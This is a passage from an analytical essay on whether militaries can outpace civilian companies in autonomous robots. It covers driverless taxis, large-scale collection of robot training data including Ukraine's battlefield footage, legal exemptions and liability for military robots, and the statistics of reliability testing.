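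Other companies besides Waymo also offer driverless rides. The Chinese company Baidu said its Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and another Chinese company, WeRide, began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi the next month. Tesla, a later entrant, started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began sending out some cars without the employee in January 2026.

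### Why companies overtook the Army

Driverless taxis arrived first partly because roads are easier to drive on than open country. For combat vehicles, this is probably the most important reason. A road has lanes and rules, and a company can map it in advance, which leaves the car to work out what has moved or changed. An off-road vehicle has to decide whether an obstacle is a bush or a boulder, and whether there is a ditch behind it. The Autonomous Land Vehicle was several times slower off the road than on it, and the Army was still complaining about off-road software in 2024.

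Rough ground and jamming cannot explain the Army's late start on its own bases. The Defense Department has more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks, many of which carry soldiers and supplies around bases with paved roads and no enemy. In May 2026 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, offered up to $30 million in prizes for driverless replacements. Five teams are now testing at Fort Benning and Fort Hood, as Nieberg (2026) reported in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*. At Fort Benning, human drivers first map the approved routes, much as Waymo's do in a new city. One team pairs Overland AI, which grew out of RACER research, with Gatik, which developed driverless delivery trucks for retailers.

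Mileage is a better explanation. Soldiers at Fort Polk recorded a total of 2,000 miles over several years. At its third-quarter rate, Waymo's California fleet covers that distance in about eight minutes. The difference matters because collisions are rare. Waymo's cars had about one every 166,000 miles. An army truck with the same collision rate would have about a 1 percent chance of a collision in 2,000 miles. A truck with ten times that rate would still have only about an 11 percent chance, so the Army could learn very little about which truck it has from a collision-free trial of that size.

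But high mileage is partly a result of success. Waymo could not have sent out thousands of driverless cars until they were reasonably safe, and before 2020 Google, rather than passengers, paid for nearly all of its miles. Patient private capital therefore came before the high mileage.

Most of the private investors in driverless taxis gave up. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. But several companies were trying at once, and only one had to persist for driverless taxis to arrive. The Army had plenty of money too. It spent roughly $18 billion on the Future Combat System, although only part of that went to robots.

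Google and its successors probably kept going because the market was so large. A driver's pay is a large part of the cost of a taxi ride, so a company that removes the driver can hope to earn money on every trip in every city. The Army already employs its drivers, and in peacetime it saves little by automating their trucks. Its strongest reason to automate was to keep drivers away from roadside bombs, and that became less urgent as American troops left Iraq and Afghanistan.

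Jamming and deception explain little of this history, because the Army cancelled its convoy trucks and combat vehicles after tests at home, before they ever faced an enemy. Both do make combat harder for autonomous machines, as Steckler says. He gives the example of US Marines who got past an AI camera by disguising themselves as trees or hiding in cardboard boxes.

Jamming will matter more once such vehicles are in use, because it would cut off remote help. If army trucks needed help as often as Waymo taxis do, a convoy of ten trucks on a 100-mile trip would call for help about five times. With the radio jammed, a truck that needed help would have to solve the problem alone or wait for a soldier to reach it. Army trucks therefore need more autonomy than taxis do before they can run without people on board, though an army may accept losing a few trucks.

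The Army's changing requirements also slowed its progress. It chose a Robotic Combat Vehicle and then dropped it, and the leader-follower trucks never reached production. Waymo changed its cars several times and gave up on freight trucks, but it kept working on the same basic task and carried its software over from one car to the next. Still, Army officials kept revising the combat vehicle's requirements partly because the off-road software was not good enough for the vehicle they had planned.

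### Which explanations apply to other robots?

A larger market and more operating experience should again favor civilian developers wherever soldiers and civilians need the same work done in similar places. Truck loading is one example, because warehouses will run far more loading robots, for more hours a day, than army depots will. An army that develops its own will probably end up buying a commercial one, as happened with the base vans.

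Maps help household robots less than they help taxis. A company can map a city once and send thousands of cars through it, but it can't map the inside of every home, where people move chairs and leave things on the floor. In this respect a household robot is closer to RACER's vehicles than to a taxi. Driverless taxis are therefore weak evidence that capable household robots will arrive soon, or before capable military ones.

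For attack drones, most of these explanations favor the military. Armies are almost the only buyers and fly the drones every day in Ukraine, so they gain the most experience. Jamming gives them a strong reason to add autonomy, and the air has far fewer obstacles than a forest floor. Requirements are also less likely to keep changing, because a unit that needs a drone to get through jamming this month has little reason to spend five years revising what the drone must do.

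## Can a military order the collection of the data that robots need?

Waymo's cars gathered far more experience than the Army's trucks, and an army might hope to close that sort of gap by ordering its people to collect data. A general can have thousands of people wearing cameras within weeks, without having to persuade them or pay them extra. Whether this leads to better robots depends on what the cameras record, because different skills need different recordings.

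### Which recordings train which skills

To recognise objects, a robot needs labelled images. A person, or increasingly a program, draws a box around each object in a picture and names it, for example "tank" or "Shahed" (an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia fires at Ukraine in large numbers). The robot's neural network guesses the boxes and names, and training adjusts it to bring the guesses closer to the labels. A network can become very good at spotting tanks this way without learning anything about how to move.

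Training a robot to navigate requires logs of journeys, which combine camera images or laser scans with the vehicle's position, speed and control inputs from the driver or pilot. These logs are fairly easy to collect. A modern car already measures its steering angle, and a drone pilot's stick movements travel over the radio as numbers, so a recorder only has to save them.

Manipulation is the hardest skill to record. Developers who adapt GR00T N1, a robot model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, have to supply video together with the robot's state (such as its joint positions) and its actions. As Psiris and colleagues note, the web's text and images contain no robot actions. A person usually has to record them by teleoperating a real robot. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of even a cheap teleoperation station at about $20,000, and someone also has to train the operator,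 set up the scene and maintain the robot. Fifty people took 12 months to collect the 350 hours of data in DROID, a public dataset.

Developers also film people to collect training data. Software tracks the hands in the video and estimates how a robot's gripper would have to move to do the same. These estimates are less exact than readings from a robot's motors, and video doesn't show how hard someone is squeezing, but people can record while doing their ordinary jobs. Some companies hand out grippers with cameras attached, so that the users' movements are more like a robot's. Developers then use a smaller amount of data from real robots to adapt the trained model to a particular machine. Without a way to convert video into robot movements, footage from soldiers' helmet cameras would be of little use for teaching robots to handle objects.

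### How much data developers have, and what more of it buys

The table compares some large recent data collections. The figures come from Ma and colleagues, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Generalist's *GEN-1*, Dyna Robotics (2026) and Steckler (for Waymo).

| Dataset, or model trained on it | Hours | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Teleoperated robot arms |
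| AgiBot World | 2,976 | 100 teleoperated robots |
| LingBot-VLA | About 20,000 | Two-armed robots of nine types |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | People using handheld grippers |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 14,228 factory workers wearing cameras |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | People wearing recording devices |
| Waymo's latest dataset | Over 500,000 | Cars on public roads |
| DYNA-2 | Over 1,000,000 | First-person video of people |

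Video of people is surprisingly good training material for robots. Ma and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The copy that started with human video succeeded 52.5 percent more often in familiar conditions and 90 percent more often in unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety in human video. Teleoperated robots mostly repeat scripted tasks at fixed workstations, while people move around kitchens and workshops.

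More hours of human video also help, but each extra hour helps less than the one before. Ma and colleagues fitted the curve L = a − b ln D, where L is the error in predicting a robot's next action, D is the number of hours of video, and a and b are constants. On tasks left out of the final round of training, the error fell from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000, so each doubling of the hours removed roughly 0.0005. *EgoScale* (2026) found an almost perfect fit to the same kind of curve between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, and real robots performed better as the error fell.

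In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video to robot data made the robot perform worse until the dataset reached about 1,000 hours, after which it helped. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) held the robot data fixed and found that success on four dexterous tasks rose with each increase in human video, up to 7,831 hours.

Dyna ran the largest test so far. According to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company's robots averaged 20 percent on 14 tasks after training on 1,000 hours of human video, 28 percent after 10,000, 45 percent after 100,000 and 53 percent after a million. Performance on some tasks jumped suddenly. The robots never managed to turn a key in a lockbox after training on 100,000 hours or fewer, but did so 90 percent of the time after a million. An army that could collect ten times as much data as anyone else might therefore gain a few abilities that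 nobody else has.

Counting hours of data can mislead, though, because new environments and objects are often worth more than further recordings of the same conditions, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes. This puts militaries at a disadvantage, since they train people to do tasks in a standard way. Variety also has limits. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that a robot can cope with many unfamiliar objects and still lack the precision that a delicate job requires.

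### What a commander may order

American soldiers must obey lawful orders that serve a military purpose. An order to wear a camera during an exercise would very likely qualify, and so would an order to fit recorders to trucks or save the control signals from drone flights. The Army has recorded exercises for decades. At the National Training Center in California, instruments track vehicles and simulated shots so that officers can review the battle afterwards. Those records show who was where and who hit whom, which helps in teaching officers but gives a robot little to imitate.

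Consent rules probably would not stop the Pentagon from compelling recordings of ordinary work. A federal statute, section 980 of Title 10, bars it from paying for research that uses a person as an experimental subject without informed consent. Department rules also forbid superiors to influence a subordinate's decision about joining a study. But these protections mainly concern research about people. Filming a mechanic changing a tyre, in order to train a robot, is not obviously an experiment on the mechanic, and the federal research rules exempt some operational activities that support defence. The Pentagon would more likely need consent to test a new headset on soldiers or to study how their heart rates change under stress.

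The need for secrecy may constrain the Pentagon more. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes. Two months later people noticed that it revealed the outlines of military bases, and in August 2018 the Pentagon banned location-tracking features in operational areas. Video from thousands of helmets would reveal much more than exercise routes did. It would also record medical treatment, private conversations and, on overseas bases, foreign civilians whose countries have their own privacy laws.

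An order also cannot make people careful. A soldier who has to fold the same shirt 500 times to train a robot may fold it badly, and the robot will learn to fold it that way.

### Forty million hours

Suppose that 100,000 soldiers each record two hours a day for 200 days:

100,000 × 2 × 200 = 40 million hours a year.

That is 80 times Waymo's latest dataset and 40 times what Dyna used. The equipment does not have to cost much. Topicqueue mentions an open design for a head-mounted camera rig that uses less than $200 of parts, so 100,000 rigs might cost about $20 million.

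The comparison with Waymo overstates the military's advantage, because it counts everything the soldiers could film but only the data Waymo trains on, which is presumably a selection of what its cars record. Waymo's California fleet drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about two million hours at an average of 15 to 20 miles per hour. Measured against everything those cars could film, the military's advantage shrinks from 80 times to about five. The cars also log their own steering and braking, while software would have to infer the soldiers' hand movements from video.

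Moving the video would be awkward but feasible. At two gigabytes an hour, the soldiers would produce 400 terabytes a day. A base with fibre connections could upload its share, but patrols and ships would have to bring theirs back on drives.

Labelling was a bigger problem when people had to do it. Xiaomi's engineers used a vision-language model to describe each short segment of their recordings, and labelled more than 100,000 hours in about two weeks. At that pace, 40 million hours would take about 15 years, or one year with 15 times as much computing. The Pentagon could afford that much computing, though it would be expensive for a university.

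The content of the recordings matters most. Soldiers spend much of the day waiting, marching, sitting in classrooms and typing. Suppose they spend one hour in five on manual tasks that a robot could usefully learn. That leaves 8 million hours. If reviewers have to withhold half of those for secrecy or privacy, 4 million remain. If nine-tenths of the remaining hours show the same few jobs on the same equipment, about 400,000 hours add anything new.

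These fractions are guesses, and more generous ones would leave several million hours. The discount for repetition is the most debatable, because civilian video is repetitive too. Still, 400,000 hours would be a valuable dataset. *ZEGO* (2026) infers from Dyna's results that tens to hundreds of thousands of hours of clean, first-person manipulation footage are needed. With 400,000 hours, the army would be about level with the leading companies. Even if all 40 million hours were useful, going from one million to 40 million would reduce the error by about as much as going from 125 hours to 5,000 did. This assumes that the curve from *HumanScale* holds that far, which nobody has tested.

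An army could instead order soldiers to teleoperate robots, which would produce the action records that helmet cameras don't capture. A thousand soldiers working six hours a day for 200 days would work 1.2 million hours. The yield of data would probably be much lower, given that the published AgiBot dataset has about 30 hours for each of its 100 robots. But even a tenth of 1.2 million hours would be about six times the 20,000 or so hours that Ma and colleagues estimate for all public robot data. At $20,000 a station, the equipment would cost $20 million.

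This is a better plan than the helmet cameras, but it doesn't depend much on compulsion, because a company can hire a thousand operators. The Pentagon has to pay its soldiers too, and probably pays them more than most companies pay for this work. Ordering people to do the work would save significant money mainly in countries with poorly paid conscripts.

### What the Pentagon does with the data it already has

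The US armed forces have had trouble using even the data they routinely collect. Steckler quotes the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army effort to supply its programmes with trustworthy AI, who said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape". It was scattered and unlabelled. The technology chief of a Navy AI task force said the Navy was capturing only a minuscule percentage of the data its warships produce. Both services had the authority to order more recording, but they lacked the people and systems to save the data, label it and get it to developers.

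The lack of data limits both uncrewed ships and small drones. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that these ships still detect whales and pods of dolphins less well than people do, because there is so little training data. High-flying aircraft can compare the ground below with plentiful satellite images, but small drones flying near the ground have no comparable set of images.

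The Pentagon has since made some progress on labelling and sharing its data. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, hired the American company Enabled Intelligence to label images under a contract worth up to $708 million. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told the services to catalogue their data and share it more freely. That addresses the Linchpin manager's complaint about scattered data, but cataloguing data does not label it. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported in June that Enabled Intelligence also plans to train targeting software for drone swarms on 500,000 hours of combat video from Ukraine.

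### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine is the best example of a military with data that no company could match. Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA estimated that it had about 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024 (cited in Macaulay, 2026, *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*). The collection grows by terabytes a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

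Orders explain only part of this. Crews need live video to fly their drones, so most of the footage would exist even if nobody wanted to train AI. Units also have a reason to hand it over, because Ukraine's government gives them points for strikes that officials verify from uploaded video. They spend the points on new drones and other equipment. Macaulay reports about 820,000 verified strikes in 2025.

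The recordings feed into Delta, the battlefield software that began as a volunteers' map. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the defence ministry centre behind Delta used the recordings to build Avengers Labs, a platform with more than 5 million labelled frames. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only about 46 hours of continuous video. They cover many more hours of footage because labellers usually choose frames that are well apart, since neighbouring ones are nearly identical. But the labelled portion is clearly a tiny part of what Ukraine has filmed.

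Labels let developers select only the data they need. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, the volunteer group that helped to develop Ukraine's drones, told the think tank CEPA that a company building an interceptor for Shahed drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles, not pictures of trenches. The data also goes out of date. Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their tanks, and a network trained only on older pictures may not recognise them. An army therefore has to keep collecting data, which favours armies that are at war.

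Ukraine opened the data to outsiders in stages:

- In January 2026 it launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure system built with the American software company Palantir, in which Ukrainian defence companies can train and check their models (Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). It contains visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets in different weather, at different times of day and from different sensors.
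- On March 12 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train their models on Ukrainian data too (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026)).
- By June 11 more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using the Dataroom, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies*.
- In August Britain signed an agreement for access to Avengers Labs, and in September its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it.
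- In late November Ukraine announced that it would merge the two platforms. By then the Dataroom had more than 130 companies, which had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, and Denmark had joined Britain, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*, a report in a Ukrainian computing magazine.

Ukraine releases the footage after a delay and without details that could endanger soldiers. Companies work with it inside a secure system and cannot download it. Ukraine therefore keeps the data but gives up some of the advantage, because foreign companies can use the data to improve products that they may sell to others.

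The recognition software seems to be in heavy use. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

Macaulay's conclusion that Ukraine has a critical amount of data for autonomous systems on the battlefield is premature. He cites NVIDIA researchers, who say that working self-driving systems need millions of hours of training data, but driving logs include what the driver did. Ukraine's descriptions of its two platforms list images, thermal recordings and detected objects, but not the pilots' control movements. If Ukraine also saves those movements, it could have an excellent dataset for flying. Even then, a robot could not learn to load a truck or carry a stretcher from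 aerial footage.

### How civilians collect data without orders

Companies have found several ways to get data from people who are free to refuse. Tesla's customers buy the cars and have driven billions of miles using its driver-assistance software, and the cars can send recordings back to Tesla. Dyna's robots already work for paying customers in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, where they can record what they do.

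Other companies recruit people to record. The 14,228 factory workers behind Egocentric-100K contributed an average of about seven hours each, roughly one shift. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Five months later, in April 2026, the company had more than 500,000 hours, so it was adding about 46,000 a month. At $10 per recorded hour, a million hours would cost $10 million. That is a lot for a laboratory but little for a well-funded robotics company, so ordering people to record would save an army an expense that its civilian rivals can already afford.

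Researchers can collect some of the video without recruiting anyone. HumanNet, for example, contains a million hours of video of human activity from the web, over 800,000 of them filmed in the first person.

Simulation takes even less human effort. In 2025 NVIDIA's engineers generated 780,000 simulated robot demonstrations in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human effort. But simulation works less well for soft or colliding objects. According to Topicqueue, none of the three physics simulators in the GAUGE test was accurate across all 14 types of task when compared with measurements of real objects. The largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects. People therefore still have to demonstrate many manual tasks.

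China has shown that a state can organise data collection without using its army. In January 2025 a state-backed centre in Shanghai opened a training ground with room for more than 100 humanoid robots, where workers repeatedly guide the machines through everyday tasks. Other Chinese cities have opened similar centres. Governments and companies share the cost of robots that a start-up might not be able to afford. The operators are employees who can resign. Robots that repeat a script in a hall may still produce narrow data, a weakness that Ma and colleagues found in teleoperation generally.

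### Where orders would help

A military's power to order data collection is most useful in places where civilians have no reason to go. An army can order a battalion to hide its tanks in a wood, in snow and at night, and have drones film them from every angle with thermal cameras. No company could arrange that by paying volunteers. Such exercises can provide data on the army's own equipment and on captured vehicles, but not on the enemy's latest modifications, which appear only in war.

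The best use of an order may be to fit army vehicles with equipment that records how they are driven. If 10,000 vehicles each recorded one hour of cross-country driving on 200 days, they would produce 2 million hours a year, four times the size of Waymo's dataset. The recordings would include the driver's steering and braking, so nobody would have to estimate these actions from video. Civilians do little cross-country driving, and it has been the hardest kind for the Army's autonomous vehicles. Drone pilots in training could also save control signals and video from low flights, and satellite images are a poor substitute for that video. The main drawback is limited variety, because peacetime units keep driving and flying over the same training grounds.

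Orders would add much less to general skill with objects. A soldier opens a crate or tightens a bolt much as a factory worker does, and companies already have a great deal of video of factory workers. Some military jobs, such as loading a howitzer or attaching bombs to an aircraft, have no close civilian equivalent, and only armed forces can record them in any quantity. But these jobs may not need much data. Generalist reports that GEN-1, which was first trained on recordings of people, reached 99 percent success on several simple tasks with about one hour of robot data for each. Models without that earlier training averaged 19 percent. Loading a howitzer is harder than folding a box and would presumably require more than an hour of data, but one gun crew could probably record enough in a few weeks if the army can get a model already trained on recordings of civilians.

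## Can a military take testing risks that a company cannot?

The argument for a military lead also depends on armies being able to test unreliable robots in ways that companies cannot. American law exempts the armed forces from many safety rules that apply to companies. But the type of job matters more than the exemptions, because some military jobs are worth giving to a robot that often fails.

### Which safety rules a military can skip

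New cars and trucks in the United States have to meet federal safety standards. A federal regulation, *Applicability* (49 CFR 571.7), exempts any vehicle that a manufacturer builds to contract specifications for the armed forces and sells directly to them. When the Navy wanted zero-emission vehicles that might not meet the standards, Rice (1991), the chief counsel of the road-safety regulator NHTSA, confirmed that a "military vehicle" is any vehicle the military buys. State vehicle standards don't apply either, because the federal government registers its own vehicles.

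A manufacturer still has to meet the federal standards if the military contract requires compliance or if it sells the same vehicles to anyone else. The U.S. Army also adopted a policy, in the design standard MIL-STD-1180B, of following the intent of the road-safety rules unless this would degrade essential military characteristics.

The exemption matters little for self-driving software, because the standards mostly cover hardware such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts, rather than how well a computer drives. They restrict a company mainly when it wants to leave out equipment that only a human driver needs. In 2020 Nuro, which made small delivery vehicles with no seats, had to get a federal exemption. It covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year, whereas an army could have ordered any number.

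Military drones have a broader exemption. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, an aircraft operated by the armed forces under military law counts as a public aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration does not apply its certification, pilot licence, maintenance or inspection rules to public aircraft, according to a draft of the FAA's *Public Aircraft Operations*. The government body that flies the aircraft decides whether it is airworthy. But air traffic rules still apply, and a drone will probably need a waiver of the right-of-way rule because it has no pilot aboard to see and avoid other aircraft. The Army can therefore fly an uncertified drone over its own range, but it can't simply send one through airspace that airliners use.

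The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's *Recital 24*, this holds even if an army uses a civilian system unchanged. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that it is hard to tell national security from public security, which could matter for a robot that soldiers and police share. For now, the exclusion gives European armies little advantage over companies, because the EU has postponed the main duties for civilian developers. According to the European Parliament, those duties will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product.

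### Who pays when a military robot hurts someone

A soldier injured by an experimental robot usually cannot sue the government, because *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, bars claims for injuries "incident to service". Courts apply it broadly. In 2021 Cameron Beck, an Air Force staff sergeant, was riding his motorcycle home for lunch when a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van in front of him and killed him. The lower courts dismissed his widow's suit even though he was off duty, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in *Beck v. United States* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas, who wanted to take the case, has long called for the Court to overrule *Feres*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that the decision is hard to justify but left it to Congress to change. The family of a soldier who died in a robot trial would therefore get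 military benefits but probably no damages from the government.

The family could try suing the manufacturer instead. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but could not get out and drowned. His father argued, among other things, that Sikorsky had designed the escape hatch badly, because it opened outwards against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment on three conditions:

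1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that military design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess how officials make that trade. Justice William Brennan objected that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also pointed out that the defence would apply to claims by civilians, such as children on a beach where a helicopter crashed.

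The contractor defence suits an escape hatch better than a robot that learns. An official can approve a drawing of a hatch, but no drawing can show how a neural network will respond to something it has not seen before, such as a stretcher. A court might accept a list of performance requirements as "reasonably precise", or it might decide that the company alone determined how the robot behaves. The defence would probably fail for a robot dog that the Army bought from a catalogue. The majority in *Boyle* gave a similar example, saying that if an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open.

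In April 2026 the Court refused to extend the protection to contractors that disobey instructions. Winston Hencely, a former soldier, had sued the contractor Fluor, alleging that it negligently supervised an employee who carried out a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) explains that a contractor has this protection only when its conduct amounts to the government's own. A robot maker that departed from the Army's test plan would probably lose it too.

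### What a robot company risks

Companies that put robots on public roads face most of the regulation and liability that the military avoids. In California, a driverless taxi company needs permits from one agency to test and operate its cars and from another to carry passengers. It has to report crashes, injured people can sue it, and NHTSA can demand a recall.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi business, shows how much one accident can set a company back. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up on the taxis a year later. An army that had the same accident on a training ground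 would investigate it and might discipline someone, but no outside agency could take away its permit.

Some sanctions are less severe. A recall can be little more than paperwork if the company can update the cars' software wirelessly. When Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in 2025 for hitting gates and chains, it had already installed the fix.

Robots that stay indoors face even fewer obstacles. No American agency has to approve a warehouse or household robot before it is sold, and a company can test one on its own premises without a permit. Perlo and colleagues consider the existing rules for industrial robots and driverless vehicles insufficient, and they want mandatory testing and clearer rules on who pays for harm. Until governments adopt such rules, the military's legal advantage will be considerable for vehicles and aircraft but slight for robots that handle objects.

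### How many trials a robot needs

The amount of testing a robot needs depends mainly on how often its users can accept a failure. Suppose that a robot fails with probability p on each trial, and that one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p need so many trials that a robot with a failure rate of p would have no more than a 5 percent chance of a perfect record:

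(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small.

For a munition that may fail one time in ten, this comes to about 30 trials. Most disposable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, so the test would use up less than $30,000 of drones. With the American Switchblade, at roughly $100,000 each, it would cost about $3 million.

Self-driving cars are compared with human drivers, who in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, did the calculation in 2016. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's Californian fleet would take about two years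 at its third-quarter rate.

The formula is the same for armies and companies. If the Army wants to show that a driverless truck is as safe as a human driver on public roads, it also needs 275 million miles of driving. If it accepts ten times as many deaths, it still needs 27.5 million. But a company that sells a shirt-folding robot may be able to accept one spoiled shirt in ten, which it can establish with 30 shirts. The advantage of tolerating failure goes to whoever has tasks in which failures do little harm, and many early uses of household and warehouse robots are of this kind.

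A short test also lets developers change the robot more often. Strictly speaking, developers have to start the test again after each software update, because the new version may have new faults. A drone team can repeat 30 flights for every version, but a taxi company cannot repeat 275 million miles. The company has to rely on simulation, on less serious collisions that happen often enough to measure, and on the assumption that a small update has not made the car much worse.

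Even a cheap test can mislead if its conditions differ from those the drone will face in use. According to Steckler, the Switchblade underperformed in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for the sophisticated jamming there. Thirty successful flights under a clear sky don't show whether a drone will work in fog while being jammed. To get the same assurance for each of ten combinations of weather, terrain and jamming, testers need 300 flights.

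### When an unreliable robot is worth using

Testing shows how often a robot fails, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough. One simple rule is to field the robot if the expected harm from failure is smaller than the expected benefit:

p × H < (1 − p) × B

Here H is the harm of a failure and B is the benefit of a success, both compared with doing the job the old way. B can be very large when a soldier's life is in danger.

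Suppose a soldier who carries ammunition to a forward position has a 5 percent chance of dying on the trip. A $20,000 ground robot gets through 60 percent of the time. Otherwise the enemy destroys it and the soldier has to go. Per trip, the robot saves 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 lives on average and costs 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000, or about $270,000 per life saved. The US Department of Transportation values a life at more than $13 million when it evaluates safety rules, so by that standard the robot is well worth the money. No warehouse would keep a robot that was destroyed on 40 percent of its trips, because each successful trip would save only a few dollars in wages.

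But the benefit shrinks quickly if the robot endangers its own side. If it has a 1 percent chance per trip of killing a friendly soldier, perhaps by rolling into an occupied trench, it saves 0.02 lives per trip instead of 0.03. At 3 percent it saves none. To show that the risk is below 3 percent, the army would need about 100 trips without such an accident, and to show that it is below one in a thousand it would need about 3,000. The army can therefore tolerate a much higher rate of failed trips than of accidents that kill its own soldiers.

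### How Ukraine uses this freedom

Ukraine used to take one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that since 2022 it has cut this to as little as two weeks. He asked a soldier about the risk that a new system would fail at the front, and the soldier said, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Drones are so cheap and plentiful there that the military loses little by abandoning a bad model.

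The method a new system replaces often works poorly too. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A new guidance module can fail on a quarter of its flights and still be a great improvement over manual flying. If it performs worse, the unit goes back to flying by hand.

The best evidence that militaries can accept risk mostly concerns machines that a human pilots. Steckler argues that soldiers are less willing to tolerate unreliability in fully autonomous systems, because the stakes are higher and human pilots still do better. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even as autonomous technology was becoming easier to get. Ukraine's tolerance for failure speeds up small additions of autonomy to cheap drones, but its army has not yet extended that tolerance to software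 that runs whole missions.

Peacetime militaries have been much slower, even when they risked only a machine. The US Navy awarded an urgent contract for the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012. The aircraft flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. The Navy grounded the fleet for months after accidents in 2020, and in 2024 it decided to get rid of the aircraft. The contract alone was worth $262 million, so the Navy could not treat a Fire Scout as disposable. The Pentagon also has its own test requirements, which the exemptions from civilian law do not remove.

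### Soldiers and bystanders

Armed forces that send people into danger will not necessarily accept deaths in a trial. In April 2000 a V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed in Arizona during an operational test, killing all 19 marines on board. After another fatal crash that December, the Marine Corps stopped flying the Osprey for about 17 months. *Feres* protected the government from the families' lawsuits, but Congress, the press and the marines who would have to fly in the aircraft could still object to the programme.

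An officer can order a platoon to stand near an experimental robot, but a company has no such power over its staff. It can pay test drivers and technicians to take some risk, as Waymo did for years, but they can resign if they think the machine is dangerous. The power to give orders is useful mainly for trials that need many people at once, such as sending robots through a battalion's positions at night. The officer still has to work with the soldiers afterwards, and if they don't trust the robot, they will find ways not to use it.

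The easiest way to protect bystanders is to keep them away, and armies have a lot of empty land. White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico covers about 3,200 square miles. Few companies could find a similar place to test a fast, heavy robot that might crash. This is an advantage for cross-country driving and low flying, perhaps a bigger one than any of the legal exemptions. But a robot that has only practised on an empty range has learned little about people. It has to be tested around people before it can work in a town or an army camp, and those tests pose much the same risk to bystanders as Waymo's do.

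### The costs of haste

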